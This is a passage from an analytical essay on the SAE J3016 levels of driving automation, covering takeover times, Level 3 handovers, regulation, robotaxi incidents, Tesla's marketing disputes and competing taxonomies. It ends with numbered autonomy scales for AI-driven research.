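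Many of these studies put the driver in front of an obstacle, which makes people hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested takeovers without an emergency. They put 26 people on a simulated motorway at 70 miles per hour and asked them at intervals to take back control. Participants had nothing else to do in one condition and read a magazine in another.

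| Condition | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other task | about 2 seconds | about 4.5 seconds | almost 26 seconds |
| Reading | about 3 seconds | about 6 seconds | about 21 seconds |

The slowest person in the table had no other task, so distraction only partly explains the slow takeovers. This person may not have needed the full 26 seconds, because nothing was about to go wrong and participants could take their time. But Level 3 requests often come in similarly calm situations, and a deadline set at the median would leave half the drivers without enough time.

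Drivers can also retake the wheel before they are ready to drive well. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned simulator drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. The drivers with less time reacted faster but generally made worse decisions. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers who resumed control in a simulator needed roughly 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably. Measuring only the time until drivers touch the wheel misses most of this period.

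Simulator studies can overestimate or underestimate how long drivers take to respond to a takeover request. Participants may be casual because they know that nobody can get hurt. But they also know that they are in an experiment about automated driving, and they typically get several requests in an hour. An owner who has used the feature for six months without an unexpected request may respond more slowly than any of them.

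UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, sets a minimum time for the driver to respond to a request to intervene, which J3016 does not. If the driver does not respond to this request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, the vehicle must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop itself, except in an emergency or a severe failure. In that time, a car covers about 167 metres at 60 kilometres per hour, the speed limit in the regulation's first version, and about 361 metres at 130 kilometres per hour, the limit set by a later amendment. The system has to be able to drive that distance safely while the user prepares to take over.

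Ten seconds is long enough for the typical participant in these experiments to take over, but not for the slowest, and steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. The regulation is still workable because the car stops automatically if the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds.

Test drivers get more preparation than customers do. In July, SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) set out a procedure for certifying people who act as the fallback in test vehicles, which includes a skill examination. A customer who buys the finished Level 3 car usually needs only an ordinary driving licence.

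### Mercedes Drive Pilot

Few companies have sold a Level 3 car. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, credits Honda with the first sale, in 2021, and dates Mercedes-Benz's first sale to 2023. Mercedes obtained approval in Nevada and California that year, but German customers had been able to order its Drive Pilot feature since May 2022.

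A Level 3 feature can have a narrow domain. The first German version of Drive Pilot worked only on suitable stretches of motorway, in dense traffic and at up to 60 kilometres per hour. It needed daylight, clear lane markings and reasonable weather, and did not work in tunnels or roadworks. The American version was limited to 40 miles per hour. At the end of 2024, German regulators approved a version for speeds of up to 95 kilometres per hour, in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle.

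While Drive Pilot was engaged, the driver could watch a film on the central screen. A camera checked that the driver was still available, and Mercedes did not allow the driver to sleep, or to turn round for long. When the traffic cleared or rain set in, the car prompted the driver, with increasing urgency, to take over within ten seconds. If the driver did not respond, perhaps because of a medical emergency, the car braked to a stop, turned on the hazard lights, placed an emergency call and unlocked the doors.

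In January 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was pausing Drive Pilot and would leave it out of the revised S-Class. Demand had been low and the system was expensive. Mercedes shifted its focus to a Level 2 feature that also works on city streets but requires constant supervision. The decision shows a commercial problem with Level 3, though it does not show that Level 3 is unsafe. Drive Pilot freed the driver's attention only in a traffic jam on a dry day, and many buyers seem to have preferred a feature that helps on most roads, even though they have to keep watching.

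### When nobody answers

Inagaki (2018), in *レベル 3 の自動運転* ("Level 3 automated driving"), identified a gap in the definition. A Level 3 system asks the driver to take over, assuming that the driver will notice the request without delay, understand the situation and take control. Under the 2016 edition of J3016, the system then switches off after a certain time. But the driver may miss the request, or notice it and hesitate over what to do until the time runs out. The system then switches off, and neither a person nor a machine controls the car.

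Inagaki's immediate remedy was to design better requests. A year later, he and Thomas Sheridan published *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, which also analysed ways to improve it. Fernández Llorca cites their paper for what he calls well-known problems with the scheme, including requests that go unanswered and the question of what makes a risk condition acceptable.

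The 2021 edition partly addresses the problem of a user who doesn't respond. The Level 3 system still disengages "an appropriate time" after asking the user to take over, but the vehicle may have what SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, which brings it to a controlled stop wherever it is. In the committee's example, the traffic jam clears, the user ignores the request, and the car stops in its lane with its hazard lights on.

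J3016 allows but does not require a failure mitigation strategy, and it assigns the strategy to the vehicle rather than the driving system, so the strategy falls outside the taxonomy. A car can therefore be Level 3 whether it stops itself or keeps moving with no one driving. This works as a classification, but it does not address Inagaki's concern about the person in the car.

At Level 4, a controlled stop in the current lane can count as a minimal risk condition, but at Level 3, the same stop after an unanswered request counts as failure mitigation. The classification differs because the Level 3 car is designed to rely on a person to respond, while the Level 4 car is not. A commentary published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous, and this overlap is one reason to agree.

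Regulators have been less willing to leave the matter open. UN Regulation 157 makes the automatic stop compulsory. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary of automated driving (BSI, 2023) lists a driver's failure to respond to a request among the events that may call for a fallback. *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (Global Times) reports that China's new standard for Levels 3 and 4 sets requirements for when and how a vehicle must carry out a minimum-risk strategy, and strengthens the rules on informing and training users. A car that meets rules like these will not be left without control just because its user faints.

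### The user-in-charge in British law

Even if a car can stop itself automatically, the law still has to determine who is to blame if it runs a red light while its user is reading. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this by creating a new legal role, the user-in-charge.

A user-in-charge is a person who sits where they could control the vehicle while an authorised feature drives it. During that time, they cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. If the vehicle speeds or runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company that obtained the authorisation. The user-in-charge still has the other duties of a driver, such as making sure the vehicle is insured and children wear seat belts.

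A handover begins when the vehicle issues a transition demand. The user keeps the immunity during the transition period that follows. When the period ends, the user has a driver's legal responsibilities again, even if they have not yet touched the wheel. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, also wanted the vehicle to reduce the danger if the user did not respond, for example by stopping.

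The user-in-charge resembles the SAE committee's fallback-ready user, but the Law Commissions thought that a user-in-charge should have to respond only to a clear demand from the vehicle. If a tyre bursts, the vehicle has to cope or issue a demand, whereas under J3016, a Level 3 user is expected to notice the pull on the steering. The British approach puts more of the burden on the manufacturer. It is also easier for a court to apply, because a recording can show whether the car issued a demand, while it is much harder to establish what a distracted user should have felt.

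For vehicles without such a person, the Act provides for "no-user-in-charge" features, which must have a licensed operator. Everyone in the vehicle is then a passenger.

The arrangement is not yet complete, because Parliament still has to approve the final statement of safety principles. The government's draft holds self-driving vehicles to the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, expects the remaining consultation around the turn of the year. Although no law can make a drowsy person respond, this one specifies who is responsible at each moment of the handover, which J3016 deliberately does not do.

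### When stopping safely goes wrong: the Cruise crash

Level 4 avoids the handover, but the system then has to determine what counts as a safe stop. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at around 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

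Cruise explained the error in a recall notice the following month. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it moved the car out of traffic as designed. It should have kept the car where it was because the car had run someone over. The recall covered 950 vehicles. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

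Pulling over would have been the right response to an ordinary breakdown, and it is the committee's standard example of how a Level 4 vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. The committee adds that the right response depends on the circumstances, and that a system may need to weigh the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. Cruise's car had the same options, but it wrongly pulled over because it had misjudged what had just happened.

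A system often has to perform the fallback when its information about its surroundings is least reliable, after a collision or a sensor failure. A human driver who had felt that impact would probably have stopped and got out to look. The robotaxi had nobody on board to do so, and it moved before anyone working remotely could tell it not to. The term "minimal risk condition" can hide this problem, in driving and in any field that borrows it, because it describes the state designers are aiming for and doesn't guarantee that the system can reach that state safely.

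### Remote assistance and remote driving

Driverless cars get help from people working remotely. A remote assistant only gives the vehicle information or advice, such as a new path around roadworks, while a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that distinguishing the two roles was one of the most difficult issues for the joint SAE and ISO group.

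Her example was a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked car. To get past, it has to cross a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The table lists it alongside three examples from the standard.

| Situation | What the person does | Role | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi is stuck behind a double-parked car | Steers it past with a joystick, using its cameras | Remote driver | 3 |
| Same car, same obstacle | Sends instructions, which the car carries out | Remote assistant | 4 |
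| Car has stopped for an object in its lane | Sees on camera that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed | Remote assistant | 4 |
| Broken-down delivery vehicle has parked itself at the roadside | Drives it back to its yard | Remote driver | 4 |
| Car parks itself while its owner stands outside, holding a button on the key | Watches the path and releases the button if a dog appears | Remote driver | 2 |

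The delivery vehicle remains at Level 4 because it reached safety without help, and the remote driver is only recovering it. The robotaxi with the joystick is at Level 3 because its design relies on a person to do some of the driving during the trip. J3016 did not allow for a Level 3 vehicle built for driverless use until 2021, when the committee added the possibility on condition that the remote user can notice evident vehicle failures as well as requests to intervene. Such failures are hard to notice for someone who cannot feel the car shake.

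A car with a remote driver may hit something if the video freezes for two seconds, whereas a car with a remote assistant waits if an answer arrives two seconds late. A company can therefore run remote assistance over an imperfect connection, and one assistant can look after several cars as long as they do not all need help at once.

Remote assistants can still make mistakes, such as sending the car into a full cement bag because they think it is empty. AVSC's guidance, which is voluntary like J3016, recommends qualification, assessment after training, and recurrent and remedial courses for these workers. It also covers their well-being and the design of their screens.

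### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at or near the dark junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service in the city until the next day.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo's account therefore supports press reports that remote help was overloaded. The company said it had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars more information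 about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If a power cut produces 60 a minute, the queue grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 20 minutes for its answer. On a normal day, with five requests a minute, the same ten people would be idle about three-quarters of the time.

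The stalled cars did not necessarily fall below Level 4, since that level allows remote assistance and the cars stopped without requiring anyone to take over the driving. But a stop that is safe for one car may be harmful when dozens of cars stop at the same junctions while fire engines are trying to get through. J3016 describes one feature in one vehicle at a time, so it does not cover failures that affect a whole fleet at once. Such a service also depends partly on how many remote assistants it has and how quickly they respond, but neither is included in its level or its operational design domain.

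In July 2026, the US road safety agency NHTSA told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). On 30 September, California's governor signed a law whose main requirements apply from July 2028. It regulates where remote drivers may work and what licences they need, and requires companies to notify local governments during systemwide failures. It also requires "local incident technicians" who can go to the scene, since a car that has lost its connection may need someone there to move it.

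## Disputes over what the level labels mean and what they leave out

The SAE committee wrote its levels as a vocabulary for engineers, but lawmakers have since used them to regulate companies. California uses them to decide which ride-hailing services count as autonomous, and Texas requires companies to declare that their vehicles are Level 4 before running them commercially without a driver. Because these rules give companies a reason to care which level they claim, critics have reason to ask how much such a claim shows.

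### Design intent and performance

A feature's level depends on the role its manufacturer designed for the person, not on how well the feature drives. Critics object that a buyer learns very little about the product from its level. Suppose two features can steer, brake and respond to traffic on city streets. Drivers have to correct the first about once every 20 miles and the second about once every 20,000 miles. If both manufacturers tell the driver to keep watching, both features are Level 2, although the second is 1,000 times more reliable by this measure.

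The reply is that both drivers need the same instruction. Over 200,000 miles, a long life for a car, the second feature would still make about ten errors that someone had to catch, and the driver couldn't tell from its good record when the next one would come. However few errors a feature makes, it reaches Level 3 only if its manufacturer designs it to detect the situations it can't handle and to prompt the driver to take over in time.

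I find no flaw in this reply, but it assumes everybody knows what the manufacturer intends. A manufacturer can describe its intentions differently to customers, investors and regulators.

### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

California's case against Tesla concerns how the company's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021 onwards. Tesla told regulators that these features were Level 2, but the website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In J3016 terms, that statement of design intent describes a Level 4 or Level 5 feature.

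The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses manufacturers and dealers, filed accusations in November 2023. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), an administrative law judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would apply. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

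Tesla complied, but it also sued. In a court filing of 13 February 2026, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), it argued that everyone who bought or used the features had first seen "clear and repeated statements" that the car would not be autonomous. The California DMV argued that the marketing led drivers to rely on the technology too much. Four days after the filing, the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Creative Bloq's *Tesla insists it isn't guilty of false advertising* quotes the department's complaint that Tesla had agreed to stop the practice and was "challenging it anyway".

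Both sides may be right about the facts, since a buyer can read and accept a warning once and then see the product's name every day for years. The dispute was about the name. The DMV complained that the advertising suggested a capability the cars lacked, but it did not claim that the feature was above Level 2.

In October 2026, Tesla renamed "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) adds that the company wanted the change to help secure European approval. The same month, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue as a class, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving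 Claims* (2026) reports. The underlying lawsuit continues.

A court in Seoul also ruled against 88 owners who wanted refunds. They had argued that "Full Self-Driving" meant Level 5, but the court found that Tesla had not promised driving without human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *Seoul court dismisses lawsuit by Tesla owners seeking refunds*. The ruling doesn't strictly contradict the Californian decision. The DMV considered whether the advertising misled people and the Seoul court considered what Tesla had contracted to deliver, so neither had to decide what Tesla's engineers intended.

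That last question is difficult under J3016, which classifies a test vehicle by the finished product its makers intend. In 2021, the law professor William Widen and the safety engineer Philip Koopman used this rule to question whether Tesla's unfinished "beta" software was really Level 2. If Tesla was developing a car that would drive without supervision, as its chief executive Elon Musk kept predicting, then its customers were testing a Level 4 or Level 5 prototype on public roads. But Tesla had told the California DMV that even the final release of its city-streets feature would remain Level 2. J3016 provides no method for determining a company's intent when its letter to a regulator conflicts with its chief executive's forecasts.

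### One company's robotaxis at two levels

Tesla's ride-hailing cars in California have a person in the driver's seat. Tesla told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing, that all of these cars "operate at SAE Level 2". In another filing, Tesla said it alerts riders that their trip will use a Level 2 system.

The commission agrees with this classification. One of its officials said Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*. California counts only Level 3 and above as autonomous, so Tesla holds the kind of permit that limousine companies use, and the commission regards the person at the wheel as the driver rather than a safety monitor.

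Gizmodo reports that the lower level also exempts Tesla from giving the commission the detailed data that Waymo and Zoox must supply, such as locations, passenger numbers, miles travelled and stoppages of more than two minutes. Tesla markets the service as "Robotaxi" despite the lower level.

Tesla claims Level 4 in Texas. Since 28 May 2026, state law has required commercial operators to certify that their vehicles obey traffic law, record data, meet federal safety standards and can reach a minimal risk condition by themselves. Tesla certified this without independent validation, according to *Tesla autorisé à opérer des robotaxis sans conducteur au Texas* on the French enthusiast site Tesla Mag, which reports that Tesla's Texas operation had 42 vehicles at the time.

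The declaration now covers the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. *特斯拉获L4级自动驾驶认证，技术真的达到标准了吗？* ("Tesla gets Level 4 certification: is the technology really up to standard?"), from the Chinese motoring column 驾驶美学 (2026), reports that the US road safety agency NHTSA opened a review of about 1,000 vehicles after the Cybercab service began in Austin in September. The review covers how Tesla certified the car and why the company decided some traditional safety standards did not apply. By early December, NHTSA had found no violation. The column is a secondary source, but its account of self-certification agrees with Tesla Mag's.

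Tesla's two claims are consistent under J3016, because levels describe features and the person's role differs between the two services. Tesla still cannot choose a level purely for convenience, because it avoids California's reporting rules only while it pays someone to sit behind the wheel, and it can remove that person only by claiming a level at which the car must bring itself to safety. The label constrains a company when a regulator attaches requirements to each level.

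A developer of AI research systems could be similarly tempted to tell investors it had built an autonomous researcher and tell a regulator it had built a supervised tool. Both descriptions might be sincere if the first referred to the finished product and the second to the version in use.

### A ladder or a set of categories?

ISO's version of the standard uses the phrase "Level or Category" in its definitions, which fits the SAE committee's view that the numbers are not a ranking. A Level 2 feature may handle roundabouts and left turns across traffic, while a Level 4 parking feature may only drive around one garage at walking pace. An attentive driver with a good Level 2 feature may crash less often than a Level 4 car driving alone, because the driver and the feature can each catch some of the other's mistakes, though a bored driver may crash more often. The levels also did not arrive in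 numerical order. Waymo opened a Level 4 driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, a few months before Honda sold the first Level 3 car.

The ladder reading can be replaced with something more exact. Write each feature as a pair (*r*, *D*), where *r* is its level from 1 to 5 and *D* is the set of conditions in its operational design domain. Feature A takes over at least as much driving as feature B only if

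*r*<sub>A</sub> ≥ *r*<sub>B</sub> and *D*<sub>A</sub> ⊇ *D*<sub>B</sub>,

which means that A has at least as high a level and works everywhere that B does. A Level 4 feature for all freeways outranks a Level 3 feature for freeway traffic jams on this test. But a Level 2 feature for nearly all roads and a Level 4 feature for one garage have no ranking relative to each other, because one has the wider domain and the other has the higher level. Mathematicians call this a partial order. It still leaves out how well each feature drives.

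Readers nevertheless tend to see the levels as a ladder, and the scheme encourages this with ascending numbers and names that run from "partial" through "high" to "full". Specialists do it too. Fernández Llorca assumes that a fully automated vehicle can also operate at the lower levels, and he describes Level 3 as "a perhaps necessary, but not desirable, transitional step". The assumption fails for a Level 5 vehicle without a steering wheel, which can't offer Level 1 assistance because nobody inside can drive it.

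The committee's denial goes a little too far, however. The numbers do put something in order, namely how many of the driving roles the system takes on. SAE chose letters for another of its standards, J3216, which covers vehicles that communicate with one another. Warg and colleagues list its classes:

- A: vehicles share their status, such as position or sensor data.
- B: vehicles share what they intend to do.
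- C: vehicles seek agreement on a plan.
- D: vehicles accept some instructions from another party, such as a road operator.

If SAE had labeled the driving levels with letters instead of numbers, manufacturers would have found it harder to present a move from Level 2 to Level 3 as progress in itself. Letters also have an order, but few people would assume that D is the goal and A, B and C are steps toward it.

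### Quality, safety and liability

The committee describes J3016 as descriptive rather than normative. The standard defines functions and roles without specifying how well a system must perform them, and it leaves legal responsibility to the law. A robotaxi that pulled over safely three times on every trip would therefore provide poor service but still be Level 4, as long as it never needed a person to make it safe.

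Warg and colleagues report the criticism that J3016 takes an engineer's view rather than a user's, which makes it less useful for describing actual products. Users want to know whether they may read or sleep while the feature is driving, how often it will be available and how likely the car is to crash. The level helps answer the first question but hardly helps with the other two.

Defenders can answer that a safety threshold would make the levels unworkable. If Level 4 required fewer than a certain number of crashes per million miles, a feature could lose its level after a bad month or a faulty software update, even though the division of roles had not changed. Engineers would then need a new term for that division. It makes more sense to measure safety separately, using other standards such as UL 4600, which covers the written case that an automated product is safe enough. Betz and colleagues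 similarly keep the SAE level as a "level of responsibility" and object mainly to using it as the only way to compare systems, though they also think the levels could be clearer to end users.

"Responsibility" can mislead here because it can mean either a job or the blame when the job goes wrong. Fernández Llorca moves from one meaning to the other. He assigns people full responsibility at Levels 1 and 2, shared responsibility at Level 3 and none at Levels 4 and 5. Courts and lawmakers have not followed this scheme.

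In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash that happened while a driver using Autopilot was reaching for his dropped phone. Although Autopilot is Level 2, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In Britain, the user-in-charge of a Level 3 car has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives, which is more protection than the word "shared" suggests. The owner of a Level 4 car might still bear some blame for a crash after ignoring a brake recall notice.

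J3016 can reasonably leave out liability, but lawmakers who use its levels have to write the liability rules themselves. If a legal duty depends on the level, they also need someone other than the manufacturer to check it.

### The words the committee avoids

J3016 has a section on deprecated terms, which the committee advises people not to use. They include "autonomous", "self-driving", "unmanned", "robotic", "automated vehicle" and "autonomous vehicle". The committee also avoids "control", since a person can be in control of a car in several legal, technical and everyday senses at once. It generally objects that these words are imprecise and that people often apply them to Levels 1 and 2, where the system doesn't perform the whole driving task.

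The committee gives its longest explanation to "autonomous". Robotics and AI researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but it later became a loose synonym for "automated". The committee objects that the word hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles. It also objects that autonomy means self-government, while driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* adds that popular language, state laws and the industry all use the word differently. "Self-driving" is similarly ambiguous, since one speaker may mean that no driver is present and another that a system is doing some of the steering.

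Fernández Llorca defends the term "autonomous". He recalls a joke from around 2012 that a truly autonomous car, told to drive its owner to work, would go to the beach instead. He answers that J3016 leaves the choice of destination to the user, so a car can be autonomous in manoeuvring without choosing where to go. He also sees no loss of autonomy when a car learns the colour of a traffic light by radio instead of by camera. Since dictionaries define "automatic" as "self-acting", the objection that "autonomous" implies self-government also applies to some extent to the committee's preferred word.

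His argument works better against the objection about self-government than the one about vagueness. If some people use "autonomous" for a car that needs constant supervision and others use it for a car with no pedals, one author's careful definition won't help a buyer who hears the word in an advertisement. A legal definition can help, at least within one state. California's rules keep the phrase "autonomous vehicle", which the committee deprecates, but apply it only to Level 3 and above, so a Californian official can say unambiguously that Tesla's ride-hailing service there is not autonomous.

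The committee has no power over product names. Fernández Llorca mentions the term "autonowashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for marketing that makes a system sound more autonomous than it is. Critics can use J3016's terms to expose this, but a licensing authority had to act to get the name "Autopilot" removed from Tesla's Californian marketing.

### Mobileye and Koopman: telling people what to do

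Some of J3016's critics have proposed replacements. Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, wanted a description that engineers and customers could both understand. Its scheme describes a car by whether the driver must watch the road, whether the driver must hold the wheel, whether there is a driver, and whether the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. Koopman proposed four operating modes: driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. The table shows how both schemes describe five cases, based on the summaries by Warg and colleagues.

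| Case | J3016 | Mobileye | Koopman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Level 1 | Eyes-on, hands-on | Driver assistance |
| Super Cruise, a hands-free freeway feature | Level 2 | Eyes-on, hands-off | Supervised automation |
| Drive Pilot, Mercedes' traffic-jam feature | Level 3 | Eyes-off, hands-off | No close match |
| Driverless robotaxi | Level 4 | No driver | Autonomous operation |
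| Prototype robotaxi with a safety driver | Level 4 | No separate category | Vehicle testing |

Mobileye's names are instructions, so a driver who hears "eyes-on" knows what to do without looking up a number. The scheme separates hands-on from hands-off features, which J3016 groups together at Level 2. It also requires an eyes-off car to stop safely if the driver doesn't take over at the edge of its domain, which removes much of the Level 3 user problem. According to Betz and colleagues, Mobileye considers the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 unnecessary and thinks it can lead to failures by design.

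Mobileye's scheme loses some detail by merging Levels 3 and 4. A passenger may be able to sleep in a Level 4 freeway car but not in Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, yet "eyes-off" covers both. Mobileye also expects a human driver to help after an eyes-off car has stopped, for example at a police officer's signal, so the car can be safe and still block the road until someone drives it away. Betz and colleagues add that the scheme covers neither the operational design domain nor technical maturity. Mobileye sells products that fit its own categories, which may also matter, though the scheme can be clear even if it is self-interested.

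Zenseact, a Swedish driving-software company, distinguishes only supervised from unsupervised functions. These labels are easy to remember, but "unsupervised" covers both cars that may require you to take over and cars that won't. The guide *Driving Automation Definitions* keeps the SAE levels for features but also classifies trips by whether you must drive. On some trips, you must drive the whole way. On others, you must drive if prompted, either for safety or to reach your destination. On the rest, you need not drive at all, though you may have the option. This classification is more useful to a traveller than the SAE level or Zenseact's two labels, but it can differ between trips in the same car.

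Koopman's scheme fills a real gap because it is the only one in the table with a category for testing. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone. Uber was developing a driverless car, so its prototype counted as Level 4 by design intent. Nobody needs to watch the road at Level 4, but everyone's safety depended on this operator watching it. Koopman's "vehicle testing" category makes that dependence clear, and Koopman adds that the person should be a trained safety driver because the feature is likely to behave dangerously.

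He also builds a safety judgement into his scheme. Warg and colleagues report that he would limit supervised automation to lane keeping and speed control on highways, at least with today's technology, because ordinary drivers can't reliably correct a car that turns the wrong way at a junction. By that standard, manufacturers shouldn't sell city-street features that depend on supervision, however they label them. J3016 has no terms for this objection. But a taxonomy that includes it is harder to use with people who disagree, and a manufacturer with good data on supervised city driving would dispute the claim about drivers. The scheme also has no category that fits well for a user who may stop watching but must respond to a request to take over, so it can't describe Drive Pilot without changing either the category or the car.

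### Sheridan and Verplank, and the case against levels

The argument over levels is much older than J3016. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a ten-level scale in a study of undersea vehicles that people operate from a distance. In the version that later papers usually reprint, the computer does the following at each level:

1. offers no help;
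2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one option;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked;
9. acts, and informs the person only if the computer determines that it should;
10. decides everything and ignores the person.

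The scale describes permission and information in finer detail than J3016, which doesn't distinguish between asking for approval and allowing a veto. But the scale doesn't specify the conditions in which the system works or who must act when the system fails.

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in July 2012 that the department abandon levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, objected that people who used scales like Sheridan and Verplank's assumed that a vehicle operated at a single level, that automation meant delegating a whole task to a computer, and that each level was a harder step than the last. The board also thought that debates about levels drew attention to the computer and away from how it worked with its operator.

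Waymo's robotaxis illustrate the board's point. When a child runs into the road, the car brakes without human approval, which is at least level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At a junction where the traffic lights have failed, the same car may need a remote worker to confirm that it can go, which is level 5. No single level describes the car in both situations. A research system could vary in the same way if it could choose the settings for a small experiment on its own but needed a person's approval before starting an expensive training run.

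The board wanted designers to state which cognitive functions belonged to people and which to computers, for each phase of a mission and each layer of command, and to set out the trade-offs behind the allocation. J3016 came out two years later and does part of this. It lists the main functions separately, and the level can change several times in a trip. But it reduces the allocation to one number, which stays at 4 whether a robotaxi requests remote advice once a year or at every dark junction. The board's framework would show how much the robotaxi depends on that advice, but it would be much longer and harder for insurers and legislators to cite than "Level 4".

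Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, who study technology and society, criticise the levels more broadly in their 2020 article *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They argue that the levels concentrate on how a driver and a machine divide the work, and make the development of self-driving cars look like steady progress towards full autonomy. This draws attention away from the roads, rules and other people the technology depends on. A robotaxi service may need up-to-date maps, clear lane markings, remote staff and pedestrians who behave as its designers expect. If a city repaints its junctions to suit the cars, possibly at public expense, the service may improve without any change in its level.

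Their approach covers costs and people that J3016 leaves out, including those who never chose to use the technology, but it is less precise than the standard's six-row table. Two engineers can usually agree on who performs the fallback, but they may never agree on how much a car depends on its city or where the list of dependencies should end. The SAE committee could fairly reply that it set out to define the roles of drivers and driving systems, not to decide whether a city should welcome automated cars. That reply is weaker when a government uses a car's level to make that decision.

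## Level scales already proposed for AI research

Researchers and companies have published several numbered scales for AI work in science and software, and at least one is modeled on the SAE levels. Similar numbers on these scales can measure different things, because some scales track what people must supply before the work begins and others track what people do during it. Comparing any of them with J3016 requires knowing which task the scale covers, under what conditions a rating holds, and who steps in when the system cannot continue.

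### Takahashi's seven levels: what people still have to supply

Koichi Takahashi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, sets out seven levels, mainly for the experimental sciences, in *科学AIの自律性レベル* (2024; English title *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*). He credits the SAE levels as the inspiration in the abstract. He had the idea for the scale in February 2020, at a London workshop on building an AI scientist.

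Takahashi reasons that automation becomes more valuable as people have to instruct the machine less often and less directly. Cruise control relieves the driver of working the accelerator, and a car that needs only a destination relieves the driver of far more. Each of his levels therefore removes something people would otherwise have to specify.

| Level | What the machine does | What people supply | Example |
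|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Computation | Runs calculations, simulations or classifications as programmed | The program | ENIAC computing shell trajectories in 1946 |
| 1: Search in a closed system | Finds solutions that it can score without outside data | The search space and the scoring function | AlphaGo, theorem provers |
| 2: Search in an open system | Plans and runs experiments to find the best conditions | The search range and the scoring function | A robot chemist in Liverpool, 2020 |
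| 3: Hypotheses in a fixed form | Proposes hypotheses in a given format and tests them | The form of the model, a way to generate the first one, and a measure of information gained | Ross King's yeast-biology system, 2019 |
| 4: Hypotheses in any form | Also changes the form of the hypothesis, which may call for new measurements or instruments | The object of study and a measure of information gained | The AI Scientist from the company Sakana AI, 2024, within machine learning |
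| 5: Research planning | Turns a purpose into hypotheses, a way to value results, and a plan | The purpose | None given |
| 6: Setting the purpose | Chooses what to study and why, then does the research | Nothing | None given |

A chess program can work out the value of a move by itself, which puts it at Level 1. The Liverpool robot chemist had to mix chemicals and measure the results. By Takahashi's account, it ran 700 experiments in seven days and found a better photocatalyst, but people had decided beforehand what it could vary and what counted as better. King's system went further because it kept a model of how yeast responds to changes in nutrition, picked the gene whose role was most uncertain, had a robot disable that gene, and used the result to improve the model. It does not rise above Level 3 because its programmers fixed the kind of model it could build.

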